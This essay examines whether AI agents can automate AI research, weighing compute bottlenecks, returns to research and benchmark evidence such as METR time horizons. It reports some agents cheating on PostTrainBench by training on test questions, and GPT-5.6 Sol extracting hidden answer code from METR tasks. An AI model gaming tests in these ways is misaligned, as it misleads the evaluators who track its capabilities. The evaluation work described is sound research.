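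One reply is that AI researchers have often been wrong about which abilities need a new idea. Aschenbrenner's example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Its creators released it in 2021, when the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and thought that further progress would probably need new algorithms. The best score was about 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what models will never do. But competition problems have known answers, so the example is weak evidence about how soon models will learn to choose a research agenda.

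Aschenbrenner also accepted that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and he expected this to delay full automation by a couple of years. By the time AI reached human level at its weakest skill, he argued, it would be far above human level at skills that are easier to train, such as coding. His estimate of the delay is a guess, though, and it depends on the next model or two picking up the remaining skills.

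Ball would leave the hard part, choosing research directions, to people. His 200 researchers on new kinds of model would keep making those choices, and agents would let them explore far more directions. This is the most secure form of the argument because it does not require AI to have taste, but it gives up on full automation. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Ball adds that someone must still decide which projects get compute, and he thinks the internal politics of those decisions will be much harder to automate than coding.

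### When trials stop being cheap

Researchers usually test an idea on small models and estimate how it would affect a large one using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between quantities such as compute and loss. If a new recipe beats the old one at several small sizes, and the gap between their curves holds steady, researchers can extend the curves to the size they care about. Aschenbrenner notes that the first transformer needed only eight chips for a few days.

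But some ideas help only in large models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments and that the results sometimes surprise the company. Suppose an idea's value can be seen only in a trial that uses 10,000 chip-days. At the earlier success rates, the researcher would use 50,000 chip-days per success and the agent 500,000, so the researcher's taste would save 450,000 chip-days each time.

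Aschenbrenner expects agents to make up much of this disadvantage by wasting less compute. His colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of three to ten. A tenfold cut would cancel the agent's disadvantage in the example, but the researcher could have agents check her code too, which would put her ahead again. Aschenbrenner also hopes that AI will learn to predict the result of a large run from its first 1%. That would help more, because everyone would need much less compute for large runs.

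The best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of machine learning researchers already work at universities, yet they contribute less to the leading models than a much smaller number of people at AI companies. Bradbury thinks this is because academics lack compute. If so, adding millions of automated researchers without adding compute might achieve little.

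Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had not been working on language models, and that those who were did not know the companies' unpublished methods and often compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines. These are fair points, but they count against the view that doing more research can replace good judgment about what to study. If thousands of capable people achieved little because they worked on the wrong questions, choosing the right ones must matter a great deal.

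### Signs that the view is wrong

Clark says that if no leading model can train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way past. This deadline is useful but not decisive, because a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also cause AI to miss it. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

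His argument about length suggests an earlier test. Suppose agents became able to finish projects that would take a person months and have checkable results, but experts still rejected their open-ended research about as often as before. It would then be hard to argue that the two kinds of work are difficult for the same reason. The same would be true if agents took on ever longer projects but people still had to choose every question. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the automated researcher OpenAI wants by 2028 would set its own research questions.

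The key measure for the claim about volume is how many improvements still work in full-sized models. Ball doubts that ten times as many researchers would produce ten times the gains in efficiency, and thinks automation might raise those gains by only 20%. If companies ran many times more experiments, with more compute to match, and still found hardly any more improvements that worked at full size, the limit would probably be a shortage of good ideas.

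## The case that bottlenecks will slow the loop even if AI does the work

An AI company could hand nearly all of its research to agents and still find that its models improve only a few times faster, because experiments would still need chips and useful ideas would still get harder to find. People who hold this view can agree with Clark that AI will do most of the work, but they disagree with him about how fast the research loop would then run.

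In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the loop loses efficiency as companies put more compute and agents into it. For that reason, he thinks progress will in hindsight look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He still accepts that models have become central to building models, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step.

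Some of the loss comes from agents being good at lowering a single number, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of training after pretraining lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, particularly without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, people were very excited about AutoML, software that picks a model's design and settings automatically, but it never changed his job.

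Adding agents also helps less and less. A researcher who starts using three or four at once gains a lot, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40. Hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects models that manage other agents to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert expects people to keep deciding who gets the largest budgets, but he doesn't think this will slow research much.

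Lambert doesn't estimate how much these bottlenecks slow the loop, and the sharp drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 does not look linear. Progress that fast could still run into a limit, so it would be useful to know how tight the limits are.

### The steps that stay slow

Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, which puts a number on how far the slow steps hold back the rest. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes on steps that become *s* times faster, then:

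speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A version of the learning-rate project might last 20 days, with ten spent on thinking, coding and analysis and ten spent waiting for training runs. Agents that work 100 times faster would cut the ten days of work to a couple of hours, but the project would still take just over ten days, making it about 2 times faster. If waiting had taken up only two of the 20 days, the same agents would make the project about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could speed the project up by at most 2 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

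A company can partly get around this limit by running other projects while it waits, but only if it has spare chips and the next experiment doesn't depend on the result of the current one.

The law also treats the ten days of waiting as fixed, which is too pessimistic if agents can save close to as much compute as Aschenbrenner expects. How much such savings matter depends on how far extra labour can substitute for compute.

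### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it is:

pace of progress = (*α* × compute^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

Labour here includes the work of AI agents, *α* is the weight on compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other when prices change. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will multiply its compute per worker by 2^*σ*, which is about 1.4 when *σ* is 0.5 and 4 when *σ* is 2.

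When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on progress. To find it, give the inputs equal weights, set today's compute and labour to 1, and let labour grow without limit. Because *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks to nothing, which leaves 0.5^(1/*ρ*). An elasticity of 0.5 makes *ρ* equal to −1, so progress can at most double. At 0.8, *ρ* is −0.25 and progress can become 16 times faster. The approach to the ceiling can be very slow:

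| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI's writers used this model to argue that compute would soon halt any acceleration from software alone. They had no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they looked at other industries. One study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and they thought that with a value like that, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

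Tom Davidson of Forethought quotes the bottleneck argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and gives many reasons to distrust it. Economists usually estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from data in which the ratio of the two varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could change that ratio by many factors of ten. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

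Davidson also questions whether compute is the right thing to count, because researchers need experiments, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and so grow with the models. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

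I find this the most persuasive item on his list, because it draws on AI's own history.

Davidson's case for a high ceiling is weaker. He thinks it implausible that the maximum is below ten times today's pace, based on conversations with AI researchers and his own thinking about what unlimited talent could do. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He settled on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would barely affect the early stages of an acceleration but could stop it later.

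### Two opposite estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

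It rose so much that they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value labour replaces compute easily, and there is no ceiling.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models. Computing got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if staff could not replace experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

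The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this implies a constant number of frontier experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio is also doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

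In that later paper, Whitfill, Wu and seven other economists suggest some better measurements, such as randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour may be too small a change to reveal much, though. With equal weights, it raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 39% at 0.8 and by 41% at 1. A manager could hardly tell these gains apart, yet adding labour alone could never raise output beyond 2 times its starting level at 0.5 or 16 times at 0.8, while at 1 there is no ceiling. The experiment would need to give some teams ten or a hundred times the usual labour, which agents are beginning to make affordable.

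### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Progress won't necessarily keep speeding up, even if software can still improve a great deal. Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, ignoring the compute that experiments need. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy improvements have already been made, so the next doubling takes more work.

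Let *r* be the return to research, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The next doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers share it:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

Progress accelerates only when *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of software quality adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 9.5 and 7.6 months when *r* is 1.5, but about 16 and 22 months when *r* is 0.7.

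The need for experiments can raise the return *r* required for lasting acceleration. In Whitfill and Wu's model, *r* above 1 is still enough if the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is greater than 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* times labour's weight must exceed 1, so *r* must be above 2 when the two have equal weight. If it is below 1, acceleration can last only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff would progress explosively. They consider this fairly implausible. Progress could still accelerate for a while before nearing the ceiling set by experiments.

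Historical estimates of *r* are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. They read earlier studies of AI software, including one by Davidson and Daniel Eth for Forethought, as finding that past discoveries alone do not produce acceleration. AI's help with research would have to make up the difference. In 2025 Davidson thought returns were "comfortably good enough" if the elasticity was 1. Allowing for a possible compute bottleneck, he gave a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, meaning gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year and without new hardware.

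Cunningham and colleagues put the question in a form that AI companies could answer. They used rough figures in which research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, which makes *r* about 1. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI tests on one scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on their figures. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, seven more points would have to roughly triple research effort without any more staff or chips, or raise it by about 15% per point. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

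Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which the economists think is too high. Even if that figure were right, it would come to only 9% per point, compounded. The economists concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

This reassurance is weak. An average over 16 points could hide a recent change: if uplift had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have raised it by about 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists one estimate, which includes training after pretraining, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that figure were used and nothing else changed, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% per point, which a true fourfold uplift would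 already exceed. With a much lower estimate for small models, 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be more than 40%.

The economists also describe growth spurts, in which each advance speeds up the next for a time and then progress stalls. If agents couldn't improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, training would still cost half as much as before even if they reduced the rest to nothing. Some gains are capped. If a piece of low-level chip code runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, its speed can at most double. Acceleration could also stay narrow, with agents getting much better at optimising algorithms while models improve slowly at most other work.

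In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a lasting rapid acceleration.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The formulas above treat an algorithmic improvement as a multiplier that works equally well on any amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For each pair of methods, they calculated how many times more compute the older one needs to match the newer one. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the main design for language models before it, and removed recent refinements from a transformer to measure how much each contributed.

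Most refinements saved less than half the compute, and the savings stayed about the same as the models grew. The savings from replacing LSTMs with transformers, however, grew with scale. At a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, which is less than the largest models used, gave a factor of 352 for an early transformer recipe. The corrected rule for balancing a model's size against its training data contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

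Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They estimated that all innovations together gave a gain of less than 100-fold on small training runs. Much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from two old ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

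The large figures depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach's team trained models with at most 29 million weights, and small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve could change the result a lot. Their analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, they measured the growing gap directly on small models, and it counts against the expectation that agents will make rapid progress on a fixed amount of compute.

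Agents might not recognise a good method when they find one, because a design that will save 99% of the compute in a huge model may look ordinary in a small trial, or worse than the old one. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in a guest post for Epoch AI that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small amount of compute, but agents could do so if compute stopped growing. It is hard to know whether many such methods exist, since few people have seriously searched for them.

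Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may open up a new set of methods, and nobody knows how rich the next set is. Good methods are also easier to spot at larger scale. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. So past progress on fixed compute is a poor guide to what agents could find with much more compute.

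Compute will probably keep growing as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips, data centres and power supplies. It can also meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

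### What the speed-up of 2026 reveals

AI can progress rapidly even if the loop is not reinforcing itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. More productive research can speed up progress without changing this number. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

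Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and examines the latest evidence on each. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. His evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where the pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that this was mostly because of AI.

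He changed his mind most about the labour that AI supplies. It had grown quickly while the models gained only about two years' worth of points on the capabilities index, far less than he would have expected for that much extra labour. He also became slightly more optimistic about what research effort achieves, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

Davidson changed his view only slightly on whether labour can raise total effort without more compute. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the idea that extra labour is almost useless by itself. But he thinks the evidence doesn't test milder bottlenecks, which would cap progress at several times today's pace.

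The production function supports his argument. With equal weights on compute and labour, doubling the pace on the same compute is impossible if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, however much labour a company adds. At 0.7 it takes about 5.4 times the labour, at 0.8 about 4.6 times and at 1 exactly 4 times. Nobody can measure AI's labour contribution precisely enough to distinguish between the last three cases. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

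Davidson still considers compute bottlenecks "very plausible" and is unsure whether an explosion will happen. He expects automation to make progress much faster even if that progress never becomes self-accelerating. At an elasticity of 0.7, for example, software progress could reach at most about five times today's pace.

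## How well AI does research tasks that are scored automatically

Sceptics and enthusiasts agree that AI agents do well on tasks that a program can score. They disagree about how much of AI research consists of such tasks, and whether success at them makes the next round of research easier.

Someone sets up such a task by supplying a working program, a metric that a computer can calculate, and a budget of time or compute. The agent changes the program, runs it and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and undoes it otherwise, then repeats the process until the budget runs out. Before the agent starts, a person decides what to study, how to measure it and which parts of the program the agent may edit.

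### Seven hundred changes in two days

In March 2026 Karpathy set a coding agent to improve nanochat, his small ChatGPT-like system, as measured by loss on text outside the training data. He called the arrangement "autoresearch". Fortune reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they cut the time needed to train it to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and reaching its level here means beating its combined score on 22 tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000, according to a note on Willison's blog (2026). By January 2026, nanochat could match GPT-2 in about three hours on one eight-chip machine, for about $73.

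Testing the changes again on the larger model matters because, with 700 trials, some changes will look good by luck. If chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of *s*, the best of 700 useless changes will typically look about 3.1*s* better than the starting program. An 11% saving on a different model is good evidence that the 20 changes included real improvements, though some of them may have done nothing.

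Several of the changes were useful fixes for Karpathy's own oversights in code he had already tuned by hand. He said he had left out a multiplier, which made the model spread its attention too thinly over the text, and had forgotten to apply regularization, a standard guard against overfitting, to one component.

When asked why this counted as research rather than automatic tuning, Karpathy pointed to a second round, which cut the time to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and it tried new design features as well as new settings, some of which helped. The agent could therefore use other people's ideas once Karpathy had told it where to look.

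Just before the agent's first round, a switch to a better training dataset cut nanochat's leaderboard time by 44 minutes, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent's 20 changes saved another 13 minutes. Autoresearch, as Karpathy published it, keeps the data fixed, so an agent that followed its rules could not have switched datasets. The leaderboard also has rules that no metric enforces. According to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, a change must be principled enough to work across model sizes, and the code must be readable and not too "esoteric or hacky".

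### Contests, published papers and small models

Benchmarks compare agents with people on many tasks of this kind. OpenAI's MLE-bench, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. At launch, the best agent did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of the contests. By early 2026, the leading entries did so in more than 60%. Many winning solutions are on the web, so some of that gain may come from models having been trained on those solutions.

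RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, has seven tasks that are closer to the work of an AI company. They include speeding up a piece of chip code and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 means matching a strong solution METR had prepared.

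With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored about twice as high as the agents. METR produced the agents' results for longer budgets largely by running many short attempts and keeping the best, whereas the experts used the extra time to build on what they had learned.

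That was true two years ago. METR later added the RE-Bench tasks to the larger collection it uses to measure time horizons, and the leading models' time horizons on that collection have long since passed eight hours.

Reproducing a research result from a written description is harder to score. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI chose 20 machine learning papers and asked agents to write code that reproduced each one from scratch. They broke the papers into 8,316 small requirements and had a language model check them. The best agent tested on the full set met 21% of the requirements, by weight. On three of the papers, doctoral students scored 41% after 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1. The language model makes mistakes in its checks, so the score is less reliable than a measured speed. The task also begins after someone else has had the idea and shown that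 it works.

PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can improve a pretrained model with further training, which AI companies do every time they release a model. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent ten hours, one chip and a small pretrained model, and asked it to raise the model's score on a chosen test. The best agent's models averaged 23%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51%. On some individual tests, agents did better than the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

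Google had to make its version good at many things, while the agent had to improve only one. This is Lambert's point about single numbers. It suggests that the average of 23% understates how well agents optimise and that the 89% overstates how good a model they can make. Some agents also cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or submitting someone else's finished model.

OpenAI now has its own index of tasks from real AI research, which include debugging research systems, speeding up chip code, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The Decoder adds that Sol handled post-training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose prompt that covered choosing chips, launching the training scripts and checking the run. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might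 previously have done that work.

A rise of 16 points between two successive models is large, but OpenAI chose the tasks, and the index includes no human score for comparison. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. To reach it, a model would have to help OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

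### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmarks fill up, and a score of 60% on one can't be compared with 60% on another. METR's time horizon tries to avoid both problems by measuring tasks in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is a logistic one, which can be written:

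chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/T50)^*b*)

T50 is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's testers, who come to each one without any background, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the project would often finish sooner. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

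METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 36 seconds. In May 2026, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is at least 1,600 times as long, or more than ten doublings in four years, an average of about one every four and a half months.

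Progress since 2024 has been faster still. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

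Researchers outside METR have checked the trend and mostly confirmed it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

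Each doubling of the time horizon may not be the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and was close to METR's line elsewhere. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so this probably explains some of the rapid growth that followed, but it can't explain the growth since models passed 30 minutes.

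### What the 80% horizon adds

METR also reports the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time. In the first paper these horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% ones. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 in the formula gives:

T80 = T50 / 4^(1/*b*)

With *b* equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With *b* equal to 0.5 it is a sixteenth. METR's estimates for four models, which come from two versions of its task collection, give these ratios:

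| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | about 4 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |

The last row could mean that the newest models manage some very long tasks but sometimes fail at much shorter ones. It could also be noise, since METR soon lowered its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the years.

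An agent that fails half the time may be good enough for an automatically scored task, because it can try several times and the scoring program will throw out the failures. But attempts at the same task are not independent, which limits how much retrying helps. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, three attempts would solve about 63% of all the tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt were an independent coin toss.

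So part of what looks like unreliability is a lack of ability, which repeated attempts cannot fix. A company choosing research tasks for its agents can learn which ones to give them, but handing over a whole project is more of a problem, since a project usually contains some tasks of the kind that always fail.

### Why the ruler is wearing out

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so METR has few tasks for measuring a model that can do most of the shorter ones. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has more often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this collection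 are unreliable.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the top. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

Cheating can affect results far more than that. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had tried on the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude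 that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new collection of tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

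Tasks this long are slow to check against people. If each attempt takes 40 hours, three human attempts at each of 50 tasks would take 6,000 hours of expert time, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If the trend held, METR would have to start again a few months later. The new collection also includes tasks that require judgment, and people grade some of the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these tasks than on coding.

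### What the critics of time horizons say

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic. METR largely concedes that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. In a 2025 METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to use. Much of it lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. Models have improved enormously since then, but the study shows how widely automatic scores and expert judgments of the same work can differ.

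A second complaint is about what developers train on. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of the collection had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity or machine learning, and OpenAI had openly trained its coding models on both. If developers train hardest on the skills that METR measures, horizons will grow faster than ability in general, even if nobody cheats.

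That argument is weaker for AI research, because machine learning tasks are part of that research. A developer that trains its models to be good at machine learning experiments makes them better at some of the work AI researchers do.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. He uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to extrapolate METR's results to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

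The gap is startling, but some of it comes from how the comparison was made. METR never measured 26.7 hours. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, which makes an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in five is impossible, it has to succeed on all the others. When Naam compares similar models, his ratios drop to 33 and 41, which are still large.

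Redwood Research found a gap in the opposite direction on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It estimated the 50% horizon on these tasks at about 20 times what METR's collection shows, when it had expected only about four times. So the same models may have horizons of minutes, hours or weeks, depending on the work and the standard of reliability. Easy checking accounts for much of the difference, because an agent can keep trying until the check passes. METR also expects horizons to vary by several powers of ten across all valuable work. Because of this variation, the trend in horizons is poor evidence about how much of a researcher's week models could take over, though it is good evidence that they are improving quickly.

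### Gains outside the benchmark

Agents have also improved systems that companies use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and bases new proposals on the best versions so far. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up by 23% a piece of chip code used to train Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%.

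By Amdahl's law, if a 23% speed-up of one component saves 1% of the total time, that component originally took up only about 5% of it. At Google's scale, a 1% saving is worth a lot of money. But it is only a small step towards faster AI progress, and for a large effect AlphaEvolve would have to find many more such savings in code that people have already optimised heavily.

Anthropic has tried the same approach on safety research. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem with an unusually clear score. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, mistakes included, and the aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if the labels had been right. The metric is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

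share recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

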